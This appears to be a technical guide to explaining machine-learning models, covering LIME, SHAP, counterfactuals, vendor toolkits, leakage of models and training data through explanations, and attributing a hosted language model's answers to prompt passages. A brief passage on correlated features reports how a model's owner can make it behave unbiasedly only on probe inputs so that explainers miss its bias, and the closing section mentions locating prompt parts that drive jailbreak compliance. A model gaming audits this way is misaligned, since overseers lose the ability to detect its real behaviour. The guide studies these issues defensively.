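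- New device adds 0.3 if it comes first (0.1 to 0.4) and 0.5 if it comes second (0.3 to 0.8). The average is 0.4.
- High amount adds 0.2 if it comes first (0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 if it comes second (0.4 to 0.8). The average is 0.3.

The two values add up to 0.7, the gap between 0.8 and the baseline of 0.1. SHAP has given each feature half of the extra 0.2 for having both.

For LIME, suppose each of the four combinations appears equally often among the altered copies. The original payment has weight 1, a copy missing one feature has weight q, and the copy missing both has weight q². A narrower neighbourhood means a smaller q. Weighted least squares then gives new device a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.2q/(1 + q) and high amount a coefficient of 0.4 − 0.2q/(1 + q).

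| Neighbourhood | New device | High amount |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow (q near 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Medium (q = 0.25) | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Very wide (q near 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With a very wide neighbourhood, LIME matches SHAP here, but it may not when there are more features. With a very narrow neighbourhood, each LIME coefficient is the drop in the score when only that feature is removed: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the device and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the amount. These add up to 0.9, more than the score of 0.8, because each coefficient includes all of the extra 0.2.

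Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. LIME's 0.5 and 0.4 are how far the score would fall if only that feature were absent. SHAP's 0.4 and 0.3 are each feature's share of the gap between this payment's score and the baseline.

Mixing them up can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the filter blocks payments that score 0.35 or more, and the customer asks whether the same payment would have gone through from their usual phone. An analyst who subtracts SHAP's 0.4 from 0.8 gets 0.4 and says no. But the model would have given that payment 0.3 and let it through.

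### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

A model with 30 features has more than a billion subsets of features, so working through the formula directly is rarely practical. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of subsets and needs only the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee show that it is LIME's linear fit with no complexity penalty and different weights. If a copy keeps k of M features, its weight is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

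where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The copies with no features and with all of them have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both the baseline and the actual score. LIME's weights, by contrast, are a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee point out that its attributions can break their conditions as a result.

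Tree SHAP uses the model's own structure, so it works only on decision trees and models that combine many of them. The fraud score above, for example, is equivalent to a tree with four leaves, one for each row of the first table. When a feature is known, the algorithm follows the matching branch. When a feature is absent, a common version follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. The algorithm handles all the subsets together, so it is fast and has no sampling noise. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as needing more computation than Tree SHAP, and found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

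Tree SHAP requires access to a model's trees, so a team can use it on a tree-based fraud model it trained itself. If the team gets only scores from a supplier, it has to use Kernel SHAP or LIME.

### What changes the numbers

SHAP values depend heavily on the background data. Suppose the background contains only payments of ordinary size from new devices, perhaps because the team sampled newly opened accounts. The baseline is then 0.4. SHAP assigns 0.4 to the high amount and zero to the new device, because the background payments also came from new devices. Yet the score would fall by 0.5 if the device were familiar. A zero in a SHAP chart therefore doesn't show that the feature made no difference, so the chart should come with a description of the background data.

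LIME depends in the same way on the width of its neighbourhood, which has no natural value. Its results also depend on how it handles numeric features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the LIME library splits every numeric feature into four brackets by default. The coefficient for a payment's amount then describes the effect of the amount falling in a particular bracket, not the effect of one more euro.

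#### Correlated features

Both methods may have the model score inputs that could never occur. If one feature is the account's age and another is its number of past payments, replacing them independently can produce a one-day-old account with 400 payments. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's score may be close to arbitrary. Patel cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that the owner of a biased model can exploit this by making the model give unbiased outputs on such inputs, so that LIME and SHAP produce explanations that don't reveal the bias.

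An alternative is to fill in absent features only with values that fit the known ones, but this can attribute part of a score to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a credit model uses only postcode, giving 0.6 to applicants from one postcode and 0 to those from another. Half the applicants live in each, and their income band matches their postcode exactly. For an applicant who scores 0.6, the usual method attributes 0.3 to postcode and 0 to income. The alternative attributes 0.15 to each, because knowing the income band reveals the postcode.

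Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. A developer looking for a fault in the model needs an explanation that is true to the model. Another option is to report one figure for the correlated group, which in this example is 0.3 either way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive theoretical result for grouped attributions.

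#### Variation between runs

LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample at random, so a second run can give different numbers for the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Patel measured the noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP, meaning how much their explanations of the same prediction vary between runs, on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He explained 120 predictions several times each, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP, though their settings were not matched for computation. He then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bracket before it reached the model, using six different sets of brackets. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed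 by more than its own noise with all six sets, but LIME's with only two. The ranking of features hardly changed, so the order of the main features was more dependable than the exact values.

A product team can use Patel's check when an attribution changes after a model update. The team reruns the explainer on the old model with a few random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws). If the change is no bigger than the differences between those runs, it may be only noise.

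#### Cost

In Patel's setup, Kernel SHAP used 1,500 subsets of features and filled in the missing features with values from each of 40 background rows, so one explanation required 60,000 model evaluations. This took about 2.5 seconds on a local random forest. LIME used 5,000 evaluations. If a supplier charged a tenth of a cent per evaluation, explaining one payment would cost $60 with Kernel SHAP and $5 with LIME.

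A slow model delays explanations even when queries are free. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. Swamy, Frej and Käser argue in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023) that such delays are too long for a patient or student waiting for a decision. They also object that most explainers give no measure of confidence. Like Rudin, they prefer models that are interpretable by design, but they want to build neural networks that way rather than return to simpler models.

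### The disagreement problem

Developers often run several explainers on the same prediction and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explainer, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. The data scientists cared whether explainers agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the score up or down. They didn't mind differences in the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

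The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. One is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared features score 0.6. A stricter measure counts a shared feature only if it is in the same position in both lists. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods across eight models and four datasets.

| Data | Features | Result |
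|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 7 | With a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| Loan applicants | 20 | Disagreement was generally stronger than with seven features |
| News sentences | Words | Most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position |
| Photos | Patches or pixels | LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on patches (rank correlation 0.90); two gradient methods had almost no correlation on pixels (0.001) |

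In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the defendants' data. When two explanations conflicted, participants could pick one or say that it depended. They picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and the least popular method in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. About another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

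The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses gave either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. It is based on only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

#### Do the explainers answer different questions?

A common defence is that explainers disagree because they measure different things, as in the fraud example. Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with its smoothed version, and both describe how sensitive the score is to small changes. Two methods that multiply gradients by the size of the input, or by its distance from a baseline, also agreed well with each other. The two groups consistently disagreed strongly.

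Fixed settings make results repeatable, as defenders also point out, which helps an auditor who has to reproduce an explanation months later. Patel fixed the seed for every case for this reason. But a fixed seed only repeats one random draw, which may be unusual. It also wouldn't have removed most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, because they had already increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised and, for the defendants' data, had run Kernel SHAP on all 128 subsets.

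If the explainers do address different questions, developers have to know which one they are asking. Few participants in the online study said they chose an explainer because it suited their question. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who ran the survey, accept that this variety may reflect real differences between tasks, but say that users get little guidance on which technique suits which task.

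*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more about them, and using explanations alongside other checks. Only a team that trains its own model can follow the first proposal. Agreement would not prove either explanation right, since both explainers could make the same mistake.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP can do no better than guessing at some questions people commonly use it for. One is whether raising a feature would raise the score. Another is whether the model responds to the feature at all near the present input. The proof needs four conditions:

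- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the background data.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and some of the background data lie outside the range of interest.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which can behave in any way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

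SHAP meets the first two conditions, as does integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients. When all four conditions hold, if a test uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds can't add up to more than 100%, the same total a coin toss achieves.

A team can't use a feature's SHAP value alone to determine whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose two fraud models use only the payment's amount. Both give a 500-euro payment a score of 0.8 and have an average score of 0.5 on the background data, so SHAP gives the amount a value of 0.3 in both. Around 500 euros, however, the first model's score rises with the amount, while the second model's score falls.

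The theorem is about the worst case among all models in the class, so SHAP may still do well on a particular one. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that the team knows is linear, or to the two-feature fraud score, whose features are only yes or no. It doesn't cover LIME either, but that doesn't guarantee that LIME works.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tasks concerned small changes near the input, which suits local methods. The experiments did not test how well SHAP divides up a score, which is what it is defined to do.

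The suggested remedy is to query the model directly, changing the input many times and comparing the scores. In one example, a developer wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the score by more than 1%. If the score can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five queries. The customer who asked about their usual phone needs only one query, with the device field changed.

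Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to tree-based models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. They suggest developers disclose how simple or stable their model is, or show that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

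An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be accurate. The definition also considers only one explanation of one prediction, whereas a product team usually has thousands of explanations, along with test results. The favourable finding about shallow trees may not hold for many fraud models, which add up hundreds of shallow trees and can be much more complicated than any one of them.

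## Explainability toolkits from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon

Few product teams write their own explainer. They install a free toolkit or rent one from a cloud provider, and most of these toolkits combine LIME or SHAP with other kinds of explanation. LIME and SHAP help explain a particular output by attributing it to the model's input features. Developers also want to know what would have changed the output, how the model generally responds to a feature, and where it fails.

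### What each toolkit contains

Microsoft's InterpretML is a free Python package. In its list of methods, InterpretML separates "glassbox" models, which people can read by design, from "blackbox" explainers for finished models. It labels Tree SHAP "greybox", presumably because Tree SHAP reads the model's trees. The package's own glassbox model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features:

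score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A developer can plot each term in a model and see exactly what it adds to the score. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* claims that these models are often as accurate as the best black boxes. A team that trains its own model can test that claim on its own data and, if it holds, may not need a separate explainer.

The Responsible AI dashboard combines several free packages in one interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud. InterpretML supplies the attributions, DiCE supplies counterfactuals, and other packages cover errors, fairness and causal effects. Microsoft built the dashboard because data scientists were moving data and models between tools whose results were hard to compare.

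IBM's AI Explainability 360 has the widest range of methods. The OECD's catalogue entry, *AI Explainability 360*, lists LIME, SHAP, ProtoDash and the Contrastive Explanations Method. ProtoDash picks representative examples from a dataset. The Contrastive Explanations Method looks for what must be present in an input, and what must be absent, for the model to give its answer. According to *Releases*, from Trusted-AI, the group that hosts the code, version 0.3.0 added a method that finds rules describing when two classifiers trained for the same task disagree, using only the training data and a prediction interface. A team with suitable data could use this method to compare a supplier's model before and after an update, if it can still query the old version.

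Google's free Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is for exploring a model interactively. A developer might change the pronouns in a sentence and see whether the prediction changes. Google also rents out Vertex Explainable AI, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes four methods:

- Sampled Shapley estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs.
- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and moves towards the real input in small steps. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline.
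- XRAI runs integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, then ranks whole regions of the image by how much attribution they contain.
- Example-based explanation finds the stored examples, usually from the training set, that the model represents most similarly to the input.

Google illustrates the last method with a model that mistakes a bird in silhouette for a plane. If the most similar training images are all silhouettes of planes, the team should collect more silhouettes of birds. If they are mostly images of birds, the training set has the relevant data but the model has not learned from it, and a more complex model may help.

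Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates SHAP values, partial dependence plots and measures of bias. Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs users to the free SHAP library, which Clarify uses. New teams can still calculate SHAP values this way, but they have to run and maintain the code themselves.

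| Toolkit | Main methods | Access needed | Data | Output | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretML | LIME, SHAP, partial dependence, readable models | Scores; the trees for Tree SHAP; training data for readable models | Tabular | Interactive charts | Active: version 0.7.8 in March |
| Responsible AI dashboard | Attribution, counterfactuals, error, fairness and causal analysis | A scikit-learn model that Azure can load, plus test data | Tabular; images and text in the free version | Dashboard and PDF scorecard | Azure package updated in February; free version unchanged from July 2024 to at least May 2026 |
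| AI Explainability 360 | LIME, SHAP, contrastive explanations, representative examples, rules | Varies, from outputs and training data to control over training | Tabular, text, images, time series | Attributions, examples, rules or plots | Available; in May the standard installer still supplied an older version |
| LIT | Salience maps (highlighted words or pixels), counterfactuals, performance metrics | Outputs; gradients for some salience maps | Text, images, tabular | Interactive page | Available; latest release December 2024 |
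| Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley, integrated gradients, XRAI, similar examples | A model registered with Google Cloud; a suitable neural network for all but sampled Shapley | Tabular, images, text | Attributions, image overlays or examples | Documented as available in August |
| SageMaker Clarify | SHAP, partial dependence, bias metrics | Predictions from a model in SageMaker | Tabular, text, images | Files of SHAP values, plots, reports | Existing customers only |

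The dashboard's status is the hardest to judge. The security company Snyk dates version 0.36.0 of the free dashboard to 8 July 2024, and DepScope, which tracks software packages, still listed 0.36.0 as the latest version of the companion analysis package in May 2026. piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai* lists a February 2026 release of the Azure package, so Microsoft still publishes it, though the methods may not have changed. InterpretML is a safer choice for a team that wants current software, because its March releases included support for Python 3.14.

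A team that gets only scores from a supplier can use InterpretML for tabular data, since it includes both LIME and Kernel SHAP.

### What would change the output?

AWS's *Model Explainability* cites research that people mostly want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A counterfactual explanation addresses this directly by naming a small change that would have produced the other outcome. To find one for an input x, a program searches for the altered input c that minimises

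loss(f(c), y) + λ × dist(c, x)

Here f is the model and y is the outcome the person wanted. The loss is high when the model gives a different outcome, the distance is large when c differs a lot from x, and λ sets the balance between them.

One counterfactual may be no use to the person who receives it, so DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) looks for several at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, who introduced it in 2020, minimise

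(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), where cᵢ and cⱼ are counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when d is 1.

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant if

income in thousands of dollars − 5 × open credit cards ≥ 30

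An applicant with an income of $35,000 and three cards scores 20, and the lender turns them down. Either $10,000 more income or two fewer cards would bring the score to 30. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure. By default, DiCE divides each numeric change by the feature's typical spread in the training data. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and the number of cards by two, the income change counts as 0.5 and the card change as 1. If incomes vary by only $5,000, the income change counts as 2, and closing two cards becomes the nearest counterfactual. A diverse set of counterfactuals would include both changes, so the applicant could choose.

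A loan applicant can't become five years younger, and can gain a degree but not lose one. DiCE therefore lets a developer choose which features may vary and set a permitted range for each. These limits should depend on who will read the result. If the nearest counterfactual for a rejected applicant changes only their sex, freezing that feature would hide the problem from a developer checking for discrimination. A team can leave the limits off when debugging and apply them when producing explanations for customers.

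Even a feasible change may not produce the result a counterfactual explanation suggests. An applicant who closes two cards may also reduce their total available credit, which could be another feature in the model. A degree takes years, during which the applicant gets older. The lender might also replace the model before the applicant returns. A counterfactual describes the current model with every other feature held fixed, so a product should not present it as a promise.

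Counterfactuals have a practical advantage over attributions because a team can check a counterfactual with a single query, as it could for the customer who asked about their usual phone. The query shows whether the change alters the model's output, but it doesn't rule out a smaller change that would do the same.

### How does the model respond to a feature?

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average score changes as one feature changes. The program takes a set of past cases, gives every case the same value v for that feature, leaves the other features alone and averages the scores:

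PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of case i)

It repeats this for a range of values and draws a line through the averages. In the two-feature fraud filter from the LIME and SHAP example, suppose 10% of past payments were high. With every device set to new, the average score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. With every device set to familiar, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, so a new device adds 0.32 to the score on average.

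That average hides a difference, because a new device adds 0.3 to the score of an ordinary payment but 0.5 to the score of a high one. A feature could even raise the score for half the customers and lower it equally for the rest, and its plot would be flat. AI Explainability 360 also draws individual plots, with a separate line for each case, which would show the score rising for one group and falling for the other.

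Partial dependence needs only the model's outputs, but it requires many queries. Testing 20 values of a feature on 1,000 past cases takes 20,000 queries, which cost $20 at a tenth of a cent each. Like LIME and SHAP, the method can also combine feature values that never occur together. A partial dependence plot describes only how the model behaves, so if the predicted risk of default falls as income rises, that doesn't prove that a pay rise would make a particular customer more likely to repay. Microsoft's dashboard has a separate component that estimates real-world effects from historical data, but those estimates depend on further assumptions about what the data leaves out.

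### Where does the model fail?

A model with good overall accuracy can still do badly for particular groups. Microsoft notes that certain combinations of conditions make a model fail more often, and that finding them by hand has been slow. Its Error Analysis package, which the dashboard includes, fits a decision tree that predicts where the model is wrong. The tree divides cases into groups with different error rates, and each branch describes a group by its features.

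Suppose a fraud filter gets 500 of 10,000 payments wrong:

| Group | Payments | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts paying abroad | 400 | 120 | 30% | 24% |
| Established accounts paying at home | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 4,600 | 180 | 3.9% | 36% |

New accounts paying abroad have by far the highest error rate, which the overall rate of 5% does not show. Fixing the cause could remove almost a quarter of all errors. Established accounts paying at home have more errors in total, but only because there are so many of them. Developers can then apply attribution or counterfactuals to a few of the errors for new accounts paying abroad. Microsoft suggests a similar sequence of model overview, error analysis and then counterfactuals for individual mistakes.

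Error analysis requires the least access to the model of these methods. It needs only past inputs, the model's outputs and the correct answers, so a team can do it for a hosted model with ordinary data tools. The correct answers are often hard to get. For example, if nobody investigates the payments a fraud filter blocks, the team can't tell how many were legitimate.

Error rates measured on small groups can be misleading. Microsoft tells users to reduce their data to 5,000 cases before loading it into the dashboard, so a group that makes up 0.4% of customers will have about 20 cases. If the model's true error rate is 5% for everyone, a group of 20 has about a 7.5% chance of showing three or more errors. Among 100 such groups, seven or eight would appear to have at least three times the average error rate by chance. Before retraining the model, the team should check the group's error rate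 on new data.

### What explanations reveal to outsiders

Explanations that only the development team sees add little to a product's threat model. Once the product shows them to users, the data flow diagram has a new flow that carries information about the model across a trust boundary. This threat is classed as information disclosure in STRIDE, and the team has to protect the model, its training data and other people's inputs.

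Counterfactuals can also help attackers evade detection. If a thief with a stolen card learns from a fraud filter's counterfactual that a payment below 400 euros would have gone through, the thief will stay below that amount. An attacker trying to get past the filter runs much the same search for the smallest change that flips an output as a toolkit does when explaining a decision to a customer. A lender may want applicants to act on a counterfactual by paying off debt, but a fraud team has more reason to show counterfactuals only to its analysts.

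#### Recovering a linear model

Attributions can reveal the model itself. If the score is a weighted sum of independent features, SHAP gives each feature an attribution of

w × (x − μ)

where w is the feature's weight, x is its value and μ is its average in the background data. Take a feature with w = 2 and μ = 3. When x = 5 the attribution is 4, and when x = 4 it is 2. Someone who sees only the inputs and attributions can calculate the weight:

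w = (4 − 2) / (5 − 4) = 2

They can then calculate the average as 5 − 4/2 = 3. Each explanation covers every feature, so two explained predictions reveal every weight if each feature's value differs between them. Either prediction's score then gives the constant term.

Predictions alone reveal less about a model than explanations do. A linear model with 30 features has 30 weights and a constant, so an outsider needs 31 suitably chosen predictions to solve for them. A limit of 20 queries a day would delay that person until the second day, but would not delay someone who needs only two explanations. A team that sets query limits before adding explanations should therefore reconsider those limits.

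Rounding the attributions slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If the product rounds to whole numbers, the two attributions above show only that the weight is between 1 and 3. If the values of x are 10 apart instead of 1, the possible range for a weight of 2 narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1.

#### Results for more complex models

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that the problem extends beyond linear models. They studied explanations that give the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, which for a linear model reveals every weight at once. They proved that an outsider can use such gradients to recover a common type of neural network with one hidden layer. The number of queries needed depends on the size of the hidden layer but not on the number of input features. In their experiments, reconstruction from gradients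 took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions. The proof assumes exact gradients at inputs that the outsider chooses, so it doesn't directly apply to a product that lists three reasons for a decision.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that gradient-based attributions can leak significant information about whether a record was in the training data. The attributions reflect how close an input is to the model's decision boundary, and this distance tends to differ between training records and new ones. Explanations based on altered copies of the input were more resistant to membership inference. Example-based explanations can disclose membership directly, because they may show users actual training records. A hospital that used them in a product for patients could show one patient another's scan.

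Later work extended these findings to other kinds of explanation:

- Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to build accurate copies of models with few queries. A counterfactual usually lies just across the decision boundary, so it shows where the boundary is.
- Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) reconstructed private inputs from their Shapley values, and their tests included explanation services from Google and Microsoft and IBM's AI Explainability 360.
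- Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) inferred membership from the distance between a person's record and the counterfactual they received.

These experiments show that leakage is possible, but the risk to a particular product depends on how many explanations an outsider can get, how detailed they are and whether the outsider can choose the inputs. An outsider can also copy a model without explanations. Microsoft's Mimic Explainer, one of the add-ons listed in Interpret-Community's *Supported Models*, trains a readable model to imitate a black box's predictions as accurately as possible, and someone extracting a model through its API does essentially the same thing.

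People can also build models that give misleading explanations, so a customer should not rely on explanations alone to establish that a supplier's model is fair.

#### Deciding who sees what

A team can reduce these risks by giving each audience only the detail it needs. A fraud analyst may need every attribution, while a customer may need only the main reason in words. Explaining only a customer's own real transactions also makes it harder to probe the model with chosen inputs. Both measures make explanations less useful to honest people who want to challenge a decision, so the team has to weigh that drawback against the value of what it is protecting.

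To protect training data, InterpretML includes differentially private versions of its Explainable Boosting Machine. Differential privacy is the defence against membership inference in Microsoft's 2019 guidance. The private versions are usually somewhat less accurate. Differential privacy doesn't keep the model itself secret, but secrecy is unnecessary when the owner intends people to read the model.

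Stored explanations need protection too. Clarify writes the SHAP values for each case to a file in the team's cloud storage, and AWS suggests archiving old files needed for compliance and deleting the rest. Luo and colleagues recovered private inputs from Shapley values, so a team should restrict access to the file as it would to customer records, even though the file contains attributions instead of names and incomes.

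## Explaining a hosted language model from its inputs and outputs

Most of the methods in these toolkits explain a score or a label. A hosted language model returns text, so developers have no single number to track as they change the input. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and the supplier may withhold the probabilities behind them. A prompt can also contain thousands of words, any of which could have influenced the answer, whereas a fraud filter might have only 30 features.

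Suppose a customer asks the online shop's chatbot whether they can return opened headphones. The chatbot says yes, within 30 days, but the shop does not take them back. The prompt contained the general returns policy and two reviews by customers who say they returned opened pairs. The shop's developers have three ways to investigate.

| Approach | Access needed | Extra calls for this answer | What it can tell them |
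|---|---|---|---|
| Remove passages and compare the answers | Text output; probabilities help | 3 to 7, or more with repeats | Which passages affected the answer |
| Ask the model why | Text output | 1, plus calls to check the account | A possible cause to test |
| Read the model's reasoning text | The reasoning text, which the supplier may withhold | None, if the product saved it | What the model wrote down, but not what it left out |

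### Removing passages from the prompt

Feature attribution works on generated text once each answer is converted into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, an IBM method that does this. MExGen removes parts of the prompt, sends the shortened prompt to the model and scores how closely the result matches the original answer. It gives the highest attribution to the parts whose removal lowers the score most.

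If the supplier provides probabilities, the score can be

S = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the shortened prompt, y is the original answer and ℓ is the answer's length in word fragments. The model calculates how likely the original answer is given the shortened prompt, rather than writing a new answer, so random variation between answers doesn't affect the score. However, removing a passage can make the original answer very unlikely, and an API that lists only the few most probable fragments may then omit the ones the formula needs.

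When only text is available, MExGen compares the new answer with the original. It can convert both into embeddings and measure their similarity, or have a small language model judge whether one answer implies the other. The choice matters for the shop because "you can return them" and "you can't return them" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. The developers could also write their own score, such as 1 if the answer allows the return and 0 if it doesn't.

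#### Three passages by hand

The table shows what the chatbot might answer for each combination of passages, with invented similarity scores.

| Passages in the prompt | Answer | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and both reviews | Yes, you can return opened headphones within 30 days | 1.0 |
| Policy and either review | The same | 1.0 |
| One or both reviews, no policy | Yes, the shop takes back opened headphones | 0.7 |
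| Policy only | You can return items within 30 days | 0.4 |
| None | I don't know | 0.1 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time, which here takes three extra calls. Removing the policy lowers the score by 0.3, so the policy gets 0.3. Removing either review changes nothing because the other is still there, so both reviews get zero, and a developer might conclude that they had no influence.

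Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging each passage's effect over every order in which the passages can be added. Each of the three passages then gets 0.3, so the two reviews together get 0.6. This takes seven extra calls for three passages, but more than a million for 20. Treating the reviews as one unit takes only one extra call. Removing them together lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4, which also gives them 0.6. *JoPA* (2025) addresses the general problem by searching for combinations of prompt parts that together produce an answer.

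MExGen offers two compromises between leave-one-out and full Shapley values. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values but removes a passage only along with its near neighbours. It would detect the reviews' influence if they were next to each other, but could score both at zero if other passages came between them. C-LIME fits LIME's linear model to a limited number of altered prompts, each missing at most two or three units.

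#### Longer prompts and varying answers

For long prompts, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases. With the settings that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for larger models, a document with 20 sentences of five phrases each takes 20 calls to score, with each sentence removed once. MExGen then splits the top five sentences and runs C-LIME with 100 altered prompts, one for each phrase in the document. At one cent per call, the 120 calls cost $1.20, whereas 5,000 calls for ordinary LIME would cost $50.

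Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept the answers stable in their experiments by having the models always choose the most likely next fragment. A team whose supplier doesn't offer that setting should first send the unchanged prompt several times. If some of those answers score only 0.8 against the original, a passage with a credit of 0.1 may have had no effect. Running each of the shop's eight combinations five times would take 40 calls, which is practical for one serious complaint but not for every conversation.

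### How well MExGen works

To test MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the text that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the input, and measured how much the score fell. The larger the area under this curve, the better the method had identified the text that mattered. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, and allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls. These results are for models that returned only text:

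| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, one-sentence news summaries | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2, one-sentence news summaries | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

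C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, including those with models that gave probabilities. Leave-one-out was close behind C-LIME, so teams can reasonably start with leave-one-out, as long as they group passages that might repeat each other. The tests covered summaries and short answers from fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or agents that call tools.

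The choice of score affects the result too. In one comparison, rankings based on probabilities correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on text alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them performed best when judged by other scores.

The MExGen researchers also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, who preferred explanations based on a text-only score over those based on probabilities, by 64% to 31%. The researchers suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, but participants judged how well each explanation seemed to account for a summary, which measures plausibility. The 2024 version of the paper adds that participants showed no significant preference between sentence-level and finer highlighting. A team that only wants to show people the relevant sources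 can therefore highlight whole sentences and avoid most of the model calls. In a separate user study, participants found explanations from *CafGa* (2025), which lets users customise attributions, more useful than MExGen's.

#### The ICX360 toolkit

IBM distributes MExGen in a free toolkit called ICX360. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods in the toolkit. One of them, Token Highlighter, uses gradients to find the parts of a prompt that contribute most to a response, such as compliance with a jailbreak. Because it needs gradients, it does not work on a hosted model that returns only text.

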